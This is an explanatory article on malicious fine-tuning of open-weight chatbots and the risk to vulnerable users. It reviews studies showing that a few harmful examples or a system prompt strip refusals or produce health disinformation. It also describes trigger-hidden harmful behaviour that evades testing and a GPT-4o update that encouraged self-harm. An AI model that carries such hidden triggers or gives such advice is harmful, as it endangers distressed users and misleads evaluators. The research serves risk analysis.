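# Malicious fine-tuning of open chatbots to give harmful advice to vulnerable people

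## Open chatbots, fine-tuning and the people at risk

A chatbot runs on a language model, whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. One way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Doing this to make the model harmful is called malicious fine-tuning. The worry here is that somebody could take an open chatbot, train it to give bad advice, and offer it to people who are ill, distressed, isolated or very young.

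There are no publicly confirmed cases of a developer deliberately fine-tuning an open chatbot to harm vulnerable people through bad advice. There is a good deal of laboratory evidence on how training changes models, and ordinary chatbots have given people dangerous advice without anyone intending it, but neither shows that anyone has done this on purpose.

### How developers make a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in roughly three stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next, while the training program adjusts the weights a little after each wrong guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant because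 the most likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good replies, and reward the replies that people prefer. Finally, safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to respond carefully to people at risk.

In practice the second and third stages overlap. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that went through all the stages. They were pre-trained on trillions of fragments of text, filtered to remove some harmful material, then trained to reason, use tools and refuse "a wide range of content". The larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. The smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Any effect of the safety training is stored in the same set of numbers as everything else the model learned, and anyone who downloads the model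 has all of them.

### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs its own chatbot can watch for misuse, ban users, filter replies and fix mistakes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model offered through ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot roll back those copies. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could train the model to bypass its refusals, or directly for harm, and that the company could neither add protections nor revoke access.

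According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, taking a model down can still slow its spread, even though existing copies survive. Fixing a released model is harder. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it, so an app built on the flawed one may keep the flaw indefinitely. Shipping a separate content filter with the model doesn't help much either, because whoever runs the model can switch the filter off.

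There are substantial reasons to publish weights anyway. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small firms and poorer countries will use somebody else's model or none. If they have the weights, they can adapt the model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. A clinic can run it on its own machines and keep patients' data there. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that no provider can alter or discontinue a model run this way. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, also considers it a benefit that open models take some market control away from a few large developers. OpenAI expects open models to matter especially in global health, where cost and privacy are major concerns. On HealthBench, a test made of realistic health conversations, its larger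 open model nearly matched o3, a strong closed OpenAI model. Some of the people whom a harmful chatbot would endanger are therefore among those who would gain most from a good one. Some safety research is also impossible without the weights.

The weight this danger should carry against all this depends partly on how much a new release adds to the risk from existing models, which policy writers call its marginal risk. A model doesn't need to be very capable to give a distressed person bad advice. Models that can do so are already in circulation, and holding back the next one would not recall them. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, reasonably, that small additions to risk can add up over many releases.) *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, though it concedes that fine-tuning can remove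 a model's safeguards with very little computing power.

### Teaching a model to speak Martian

Google's *Full Model Fine-Tune using Hugging Face Transformers*, a tutorial for programmers, shows what fine-tuning does with a harmless example. It starts with a very small open model and 25 short exchanges between a player and a Martian in a mobile game. The Martian says "z" for "s" and "da" for "the". The tutorial trains the model on 20 of the exchanges and tests it on the other five.

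Before training, when a player asks what the model thinks of their outfit, it offers to brainstorm and asks some questions about style, as an assistant would. Training on the twenty examples shifts the model's weights so that the Martian's lines become more probable. The model then answers the same question, which was not among the twenty, with "My Zk-Zhip iz... nice. Very... home-baked." It learned this way of speaking from the examples, without anyone writing a rule about accents, and applied it to new questions.

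The trained model also became less coherent. When the player says it is raining, the model replies with a question about whether this is the outpost. Google's tutorial treats this kind of forgetting as useful for a game character, which should stay in its role and doesn't need general knowledge, but it would be less desirable in a chatbot that sick people use.

The tutorial also tests whether the model can produce the accent without training, using only a system prompt, the standing instructions that an app's operator gives a model and the user does not see. Even with a description of the accent and five sample exchanges, the model replied in plain English that it was in a cave. A larger model would probably have done better. Google advises that 10 to 20 examples can be enough to teach a new style in a language the model already has, while an entirely new language needs far more. If a chatbot's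 caution with distressed people is more like an accent than a language, a small amount of data will be enough to change it.

### Four ways to a harmful chatbot

An operator can write a harmful system prompt without changing the model's weights. For example, an app could instruct its chatbot to discourage users from seeking help elsewhere. This is not malicious fine-tuning, even if the operator intends harm, because it involves no training. OpenAI trained its open models to follow system instructions over the user's when the two conflict, which is sensible in most products but also helps a bad operator to some extent. The model still has its safety training, so it may not follow a harmful prompt.

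Somebody can also remove the model's refusals, the replies in which it declines a harmful request. They can fine-tune it on examples of compliance or use refusal removal, which edits the weights directly without further training and so is not fine-tuning. The practice is common. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US public radio network NPR, says one hosting platform lists over 6,000 models altered by direct editing. Fine-tuning away the refusals is malicious when the aim is a harmful model, but often the aim is something else. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. The developer of one removal tool objected on principle to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable.

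The central case is training a chatbot on harmful advice. Each training example pairs an ordinary request for help with a reply that would hurt the person who followed it, and the model learns to reply that way just as it earlier learned to reply well. This is malicious fine-tuning if the trainer wants a harmful model, even if the trainer is a researcher in a closed laboratory who does not mean to hurt anyone with it. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses the term for a worst-case fine-tuning test that the company ran on its own model before release.

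The remaining way is careless training, in which a company fine-tunes a model to sell things or play a character and the model loses some of its caution. Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning, along with the adversarial kind, among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a checklist, which states that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to models that other people derive from an open one. The GPT-4o update seems to belong here as well, although the developer itself did the training and the model was closed. None of this is malicious fine-tuning, because nobody wanted the result, but a user could not tell the difference.

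### Complying with a request and volunteering bad advice

Much of the research on altered models measures compliance, meaning how often a model does what it should refuse to do. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), for example, tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or criminal instruction. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe requests on average, and the modified ones with substantially more. These results help predict how the models would respond to a user who wants something harmful, but are of very little use in predicting what they would tell someone who writes that they have stopped sleeping and asks what to do.

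Whether a model refuses dangerous requests is in principle separate from whether it gives good advice. A model that no longer refuses anything may still give kind and sensible advice to a person who asks for help, because nobody has trained it to do otherwise. A model trained on bad advice might still refuse to explain explosives but tell a patient to ignore a symptom. Counting refusals would make the second model look safer.

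The distinction blurs for people at risk. Someone in a crisis may ask for something that would hurt them, in which case complying is harmful. A chatbot can also encourage a user, which is not quite answering or advising. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US research centre on terrorism, told NPR that he worried more about altered chatbots egging users on than about them handing over information, and he asked listeners to imagine the effect on someone with no other social contact. Child safety experts who reviewed chatbot replies for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) pointed out that refusing can also be the wrong choice, because it can leave a young person in a dangerous situation with no response at all.

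### Why the same sentence can be safe or dangerous

In one scenario in that study, a young user is trying to run away from home. The chatbot suggests finding a place with "safe housing, food, and support". This is reasonable advice for an adult leaving a violent partner, but one of the experts thought of students who were far too young for it and wondered where they would go.

A vulnerable user is someone more likely to be harmed by bad advice because of age, illness, crisis or isolation. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a category of replies that are safe for the general population but create a risk for a particular group. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked professionals in health care and finance to invent clients with different degrees of vulnerability. Low income, isolation, chronic illness and poor technical skills all counted,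 and highly vulnerable clients had several of these at once. The team put health and money questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate each reply on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a specific client. The rating of identical replies fell from 5 ("safe") for a generic user to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, but held steady or rose for clients of low vulnerability. In a follow-up, adding up to five facts about the client to the prompt did not fully close the gap.

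The exact figures are uncertain because the clients were invented and a model judged the answers. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 real conversations about health, taken from ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model again rated the conversations. Without background on the users, it rated about one in five high-risk, for faults such as unsafe guidance on medication, missing warnings, or failure to send the user to a professional. When it also saw what the users had disclosed in earlier conversations, it judged about one in four of the apparently safe conversations unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice, which had looked among the safest topics, became one of the riskiest. For example, fasting is a serious matter for someone with an eating disorder, though it is minor for most healthy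 adults.

These ratings measure risk, not actual injuries. They also concern a chatbot that nobody had tampered with, so they give some idea of how dangerous a model would be before a malicious trainer changed it. A filter that checks replies one at a time, without information about the reader, will miss this kind of advice whichever model produced it.

### From training data to harm

Several steps have to happen before malicious fine-tuning hurts a vulnerable person. Someone has to collect or write harmful data and train an open model on it. The trained model has to give bad advice to new people with new questions, as the Martian accent carried over to new questions. Someone then has to distribute the model, for example through a hosting platform or a companion app, a product whose chatbot plays a friend, partner or character. A vulnerable person has to talk to it. Finally, the advice has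 to do harm, usually because the person acts on it.

Researchers can carry out the early steps themselves, but testing the last ones would be unethical because it would mean giving a harmful chatbot to people in distress. Evidence about those steps therefore has to come from ordinary chatbots and from accidents. Other ways of producing a harmful chatbot share steps with this one. Careless training can involve all of them without anyone intending harm, while a harmful system prompt needs no data or training, so a check on training data would not detect it. Monitoring an app's conversations could detect either problem if the app's operator is willing to look for it.

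## How little training it takes to remove a chatbot's refusals

Training a chatbot to stop refusing works the same way as teaching Google's small model to speak Martian. The best-known experiments on how many examples this takes date from 2023 and showed that very few are enough.

### What the training program computes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a formula. Each example consists of a system prompt $s$, a user's message $u$ and the answer $a$ that the trainer wants. Fine-tuning on $m$ examples means finding

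$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights before training, $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training makes to them, and $p$ is the probability that the changed model produces the example answer after that system prompt and message. Because of the minus sign and the logarithm, a higher probability gives a lower number, so the change that makes the sum smallest makes the example answers most probable.

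A model writes one word (strictly, one fragment of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Suppose the model gives the first word of a two-word example answer a probability of 0.1 and the second, given the first, 0.5. The answer then has a probability of 0.05 and adds about 3.0 to the sum. If training raises the first word's probability to 0.8, the answer's probability becomes 0.4 and the answer adds only about 0.9. The program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the sum, makes those changes, and repeats.

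The training loss doesn't measure whether the answers are good for anyone. It also has no term for preserving what the model learned earlier, so the model stays cautious only where reducing the loss doesn't happen to change that behavior.

### Training a small add-on

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and each matrix turns one list of numbers, $x$, into another, $y$, as text passes through the model. *BaLoRA* (2026), which develops the method further, writes a matrix with its add-on as

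$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

The original matrix is $\theta_0$. The add-on consists of two thin matrices. The first, $\theta_A$, shrinks the list $x$ to a much shorter one, and the second, $\theta_B$, expands the short list to full length again. The length of the short list is the rank. Usually $\theta_B$ starts as all zeros, so the add-on has no effect until training changes $\theta_B$.

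A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the two thin matrices contain 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports training up to 10,000 times fewer numbers and using a third of the memory, with results at least as good as those of full fine-tuning.

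After training, the trainer can multiply the two thin matrices and add the product to $\theta_0$. This gives a single matrix of the original size, which runs at the original speed. Anyone who downloads the merged model gets an ordinary set of weights, with no separate part to find and remove.

### Ten harmful examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on harmful examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed OpenAI model that customers could pay to fine-tune without seeing its weights, and Llama-2-7b-Chat was an open-weight model from Meta. Each example paired a harmful instruction with an answer that carried it out.

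To test the results, the team collected 330 other harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, such as malware, fraud and physical harm. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

| Training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
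| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Ten training examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Llama needed more, but training on ten examples still got it to comply with half of the test requests after only five adjustments to its weights. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become compliant in general rather than only memorising forbidden answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo also kept most of its ability after training on 100 examples, scoring 7.46 out of 10 on a standard test of general skills, compared with 8.00 before.

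Low-rank adaptation worked as well as full training. With 100 examples, it brought Llama's rate to 80.6%, compared with 80.0% when training could change every weight, so an attacker with modest hardware loses very little by using it.

OpenAI screens the data that its customers upload, but as far as the researchers could tell, their examples did not trigger the screening. A stricter filter could have caught the 100 harmful examples, because GPT-4 gave all of them the top score for harmfulness. OpenAI can therefore catch more harmful training data on its own service, but Meta cannot screen the data that people use to train copies of Llama on their own machines.

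Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, found much the same in a wider set of open models. They trained eight models from five organisations on 100 examples each, with about one hour of computing on one specialised chip. They then asked 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects absent from the training data. The original models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and the trained ones to between 98% and 99.5%, with little change in general ability. The training examples were all single exchanges in English, yet a trained Llama model also complied with 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The trained models also kept giving unsafe replies in most of the longer conversations that the team tried.

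### Ordinary examples

A model can also lose some of its refusals when nobody is trying to remove them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on popular public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. Training on one collection of about 50,000 examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (The starting rates differ a little from those in the table because the team used a different system prompt.) After training on any of the ordinary collections, the rates were between 12% and 32%. Ordinary training removed far fewer refusals than training on ten harmful examples did, even though it used thousands of times more data.

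The researchers had first deleted the examples that touched on safety, to imitate a trainer who takes no precautions, so a typical company's data might do less damage. The size of the loss also depends on the test. After the same training, Llama complied with only 5.2% of a public list of 520 harmful instructions, scored by a simpler method. But training in rougher steps than the official guidance recommends raised Llama's compliance rate on the main test to as much as 46.4%.

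Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the ordinary data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who turns a model into a study aid for high-school students, relies on the original safety training, and does not notice that fine-tuning has removed part of it.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

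The models in these experiments are old, and developers have had three years to improve their safety training. Newer evidence gives little reason to think refusals have become hard to remove from open models. The 20 modified models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* complied far more often than the originals, and OpenAI took the risk seriously enough to do its own malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before releasing it.

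*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. This comparison deserves some caution because the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. The tests also concerned cyberattacks, so the results do not carry over directly to health advice.

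Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 with its restrictions removed. The altered model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Other people quickly altered the model too. By early October, Hugging Face, the main hosting platform, had taken down one altered copy whose maker advertised it for cyberattacks. The same maker offers another copy and says it refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests.

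For this reason, good behaviour in a test of the original model is only partly reassuring. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, examined the previous version, GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's safeguards and security as "mixed". A better result would have mattered for people who use the model unmodified, but it would have been little evidence of how the model behaves after someone changes its weights.

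The counts of ten and 100 examples come from 2023 models, and a current model might need more or fewer. An attacker could presumably afford many more, since the original run cost no more than a few dollars.

### Giving instructions instead of training

Someone who wants a chatbot that misleads sick people may not have to train anything. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, used system prompts to instruct five well-known models to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal and scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions, twice each. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV spreads through the air, that certain diets cure cancer and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

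GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 of their answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. The test used only ten questions, and all five models have since been replaced by newer ones. Still, the gap is too wide to be due to chance, and it suggests that a developer can train a model to resist a malicious operator at least some of the time.

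In one way, this study is closer to the danger than the fine-tuning experiments are. The users asked health questions and wanted true answers, only the operator had bad intentions, and the harm came from the false answers users received. The study also means that malicious fine-tuning is often unnecessary, because an operator who runs a single app and picks a compliant model would need only a paragraph of instructions.

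Fine-tuning is more useful to someone who wants the harmful behaviour to last, and it can work where instructions fail. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote a system prompt that demanded complete obedience. With the prompt alone, neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor Llama fully carried out any of the 330 harmful instructions. The team then trained both models on ten examples that fitted the prompt. The examples contained only declarations of obedience and harmless tasks, and none of the filters the team tried flagged them. After this training, with the same prompt in place, GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out 87.3% of the harmful instructions and Llama up to 72.1%.

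Trained behaviour also stays with the model wherever it is used. A system prompt belongs to one app, and a company that hosts the model for the app's operator can read the prompt and object. If somebody publishes fine-tuned weights, other people may build apps on them with decent system prompts and pass the behaviour on without knowing. It is less clear how much of the behaviour would remain with a decent prompt, because Qi and colleagues always tested their models with the system prompt they had used in training.

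Fine-tuning can also hide harmful behaviour until a certain cue appears in the conversation. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave this way. Without the cue, the model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of the test instructions, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the cue, it did so for 63.3%. A buyer or hosting platform that ran the standard test without the cue would probably have passed the model.

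### What counts as a harmful reply

All these percentages depend on how replies are judged to be harmful. The simplest method is to search each reply for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology, and count everything else as compliance. Qi and colleagues show how this method can misclassify replies. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote an article concluding that there was no such link, but the search counted it as harmful because it contained no apology. The search also counted real instructions for crimes as refusals because they mentioned that the act was illegal.

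The team therefore had GPT-4 read the company's usage policy, the request and the reply, and explain its reasoning before giving a score. A reply scores 1 if the model declines or steers the conversation somewhere acceptable, and 5 if it does exactly what the user wanted in breach of the policy. The team compared these scores with human ones on 400 replies. Agreement on the exact score was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.79 when the scores were used only to judge whether a reply was harmful. The human raters were four of the paper's authors, so the comparison tests consistency more than it provides an independent verdict, but the method looks sound for its purpose.

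The scale is meant to measure compliance. Its top score goes to a reply that gives users exactly what they asked for, so it is poorly suited to scoring dangerous advice given to a person who only asked how to get through a bad night.

Qi and colleagues also left health advice out of their test because the models mostly answered such requests already, even though OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited using its models to diagnose people or tell them how to treat a condition. Yang and colleagues included health questions in their list of forbidden ones, such as how to treat chronic pain. Answering that question might break a policy, but a careful answer could help the person. Neither approach measures whether the advice was correct.

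In one of the exchanges that Qi and colleagues published, a user asks about hiding self-harm. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed concern and urged the user to talk to someone they trusted. After training on 100 harmful examples, none of which the team had chosen with such users in mind, the model answered the question. Losing the refusal could be enough to endanger that user. But all 330 test instructions were requests that a model should refuse, and many people in distress never make such a request.

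## Why safety behaviour is so easily lost

Fine-tuning a chatbot on ten harmful examples can remove many of its refusals while leaving most of its other abilities intact. A good explanation has to account for both effects, and should also account for the accidental loss of safety behaviour after training on harmless data. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2024. These overlap, and more than one could be true, but some apply to a trainer who wants a harmful model and others only to a company that damages its own model by accident.

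### The first few words of a reply

The simplest explanation is that safety training changes little besides how a reply begins. Llama-2-7b-Chat, the Meta model from the ten-example experiment, began 96.1% of its replies to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tried such openings on the base model, which had only gone through pre-training. Without a forced opening, it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the team forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and other refusal openings reduced it to between 5% and 16%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to comply.

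Safety training can succeed by making a few opening phrases likely, and little in the process pushes the model to change beyond that. Human-written training examples don't include replies that start helping with a crime and then break off to refuse. When developers instead reward a model for its own good replies, it soon opens nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so training almost never penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

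To see whether this had happened, the team compared the chat model with the base model word by word, using a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model, respectively, give to $w$ as the next word. Suppose the chat model gives a refusing first word a probability of 0.98 and a complying one 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The difference is then about 1.1. If both models give the same probabilities ten words into a harmful answer, the difference is zero at that point. In the real measurements, on Llama and Google's Gemma, the difference was far larger over the first few words than later.

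This makes refusals fragile. The chance of a harmful reply is the chance that the model doesn't refuse at the start, multiplied by the chance that it then continues harmfully. With invented values of 0.02 and 0.9, the model gives a harmful reply only 1.8% of the time, because it almost always refuses at the start, even though it is likely to continue harmfully when it doesn't. If training raises the first value to 0.95 and leaves the second unchanged, the rate rises to 85.5%.

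Fine-tuning on harmful examples also pushes hardest on exactly these opening words. In the sum that training tries to reduce, a word with a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9, while a word with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. Qi and colleagues watched this happen as they trained Llama on 100 harmful examples. Harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two adjustments to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of the reply. When the team repeated the training but held the first five words close to their original probabilities, the rate reached only 4.6%. (An attacker would simply leave that restriction out.)

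Shallow safety training explains well why deliberately harmful fine-tuning removes safety behaviour but leaves other abilities intact. It explains accidental loss less fully. Ordinary examples also teach a model to begin by helping, which may make it less likely to open with a refusal. But training on summaries of everyday chats raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's stayed almost unchanged at 2.0%. Both models had shallow safety training, so something else must explain the difference.

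Training a model to recover safely later in a response also doesn't fully protect it against deliberate harmful fine-tuning. Researchers gave Llama extra training in returning to a refusal after a harmful start. When the first ten tokens (word fragments) of a harmful answer were already in place, the original model continued harmfully 51.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the retrained model. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the retrained model's safety behaviour, though in several cases less thoroughly than the original's.

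There is also evidence that a model's internal states still indicate whether a reply is harmful long after its opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these states at various points in harmful replies by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The further a reply had gone, the more clearly the state at that marker separated harmful text from harmless text. The model therefore has this information but doesn't ordinarily act on it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow, but it bases this on the 2024 result.

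### A direction for refusal

A second line of research looks inside the model instead of at its words. While a model processes a request, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, its internal activity. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of raising some of the numbers and lowering others. How far a state $x$ lies along a direction $r$ is a single number:

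$$x \cdot r = x_1 r_1 + x_2 r_2 + \dots$$

If each list had only two numbers, the state (3, 1) would lie a distance of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), because 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that separates its typical internal states on harmful and harmless requests and controls whether it refuses. Blocking activity along this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, while adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga said it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

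This would explain why a model can lose its refusals and keep everything else. Its knowledge of chemistry or medicine lies elsewhere, and only the control between that knowledge and the reply has to change. Refusal removal, which edits the weights directly, exploits this. The finding is only suggestive for fine-tuning, because Arditi and colleagues did not retrain the models and so did not show that harmful examples act through the same direction.

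*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model it tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, of questions too vague to answer, and of requests for professional advice that a chatbot isn't qualified to give. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs were nearly unrelated. But strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

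Blocking the main safety direction was more selective. Refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. These safety refusals included caution about giving unqualified professional advice. Someone who disables a chatbot's refusals in order to get help with hacking may therefore also disable its reluctance to act as a doctor.

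Recognising harm seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of chatbot safety across languages, describes 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction in the model's internal activity for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different points in the text. Some disguised requests suppressed the refusal while the model's internal activity still marked them as harmful.

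### A small change that acts on unsafe requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied what safety training does to a model's weights, which neither of these findings shows. They used an artificial language simple enough to control completely. Each input combines an operation with some content, and whether the input is safe depends on the combination. Similarly, in English, asking how to design a bomb is unsafe, but asking how to design a bicycle or about the history of bombs is not. The team trained a small model on the artificial language, gave it safety training by three common methods, and compared the weights before and after.

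If $\theta_0$ is one of the model's matrices before safety training and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that safety training makes to it, the matrix turns an incoming list of numbers $x$ into

$$y = \theta_0 x + \Delta\theta\, x$$

The second term was close to zero for safe inputs, so the model treated them much as before. For unsafe inputs, it was substantially larger and pointed in directions that the original matrix hardly used. This moved the unsafe inputs into a separate cluster, where the model had learned to refuse. One direction accounted for about 62% of the variation in that cluster, compared with 12% among safe inputs, which fits the idea of a dominant direction for refusal.

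The team then varied the strength of the change. Raising it from zero to its full value mainly altered how the model handled unsafe inputs. Raising it further made the model trained with the weakest of the three methods more resistant to jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Successful jailbreaks produced internal activity so similar to that of safe inputs that $\Delta\theta$ barely acted on them. Tests on two generations of Llama models showed similar clusters and similarly specialised changes, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the artificial language.

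Later training should be able to easily cancel a small, specialised addition to the weights without much effect on anything else. This is an inference, because the main experiments of Jain and colleagues concern jailbreaks, not later retraining.

If chatbots work this way, a model would treat a distressed message that asks for nothing forbidden as a safe input. The weights that produce refusals would have little effect on the reply, so a careful reply would have to come from something else the model learned.

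### How harmless training can turn harmful

It is still puzzling that teaching a model to solve maths problems can make it more willing to help criminals, because simple geometry suggests that it shouldn't. A model with $n$ weights can change in $n$ independent directions. Suppose only $d$ of them matter to safety, and training on an unrelated task pushes the weights in a random direction. On average, a fraction $d/n$ of the push's squared length lies along the safety directions. With 1,000 such directions in a model of 7 billion weights, that is about one part in seven million.

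Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the push may indeed start out harmless and then turn. Training always moves the weights in the direction that reduces the errors on the new task fastest, like a walker who always takes the steepest way downhill. On curved ground the steepest way keeps changing, and a walker who sets off parallel to a cliff can end up heading for it. The paper sets out three conditions, which together it calls the Alignment Instability Condition:

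1. Low-rank sensitivity: a safety skill depends strongly on a small number of directions in the weights and hardly at all on the others.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first push from the new task has almost no component along those sensitive directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as training continues, the curvature of the new task's errors bends the path into the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least $\gamma$.

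Under these conditions, the distance that the weights move into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time $t$. The damage to the safety skill, meaning the fall in the log-probability that the model gives to ideal replies, grows with the square of that distance. Leaving out smaller terms, and measuring distance in units that allow for how sensitive each direction is, this gives

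$$\text{damage} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Training for twice as long can do sixteen times the damage to a model's safety behaviour, so a company that checks its model early in training and finds nothing wrong could badly underestimate the effect of further training.

Training on harmful data damages safety behaviour without any of this curvature. The examples push the model along the sensitive directions from the first step, so the distance grows in proportion to $t$ and the damage in proportion to $t^2$. Early in training $t^2$ is much larger than $t^4$, which is consistent with Llama losing most of its refusals after six adjustments. Springer and colleagues mention this as the simpler case, but their main result is about accidental damage.

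The result is less firm than the paper's word "inevitable" suggests. The proof assumes that the model is perfect at its safety skills before fine-tuning, although according to the paper weaker assumptions would be enough. The derivation of the fourth-power law is also not fully rigorous, because the formula for the damage includes an error term that can grow with the cube of training time $t$, which is larger than the fourth power when $t$ is small. The law is therefore better read as a description of the damage when that error is small than as a guaranteed minimum.

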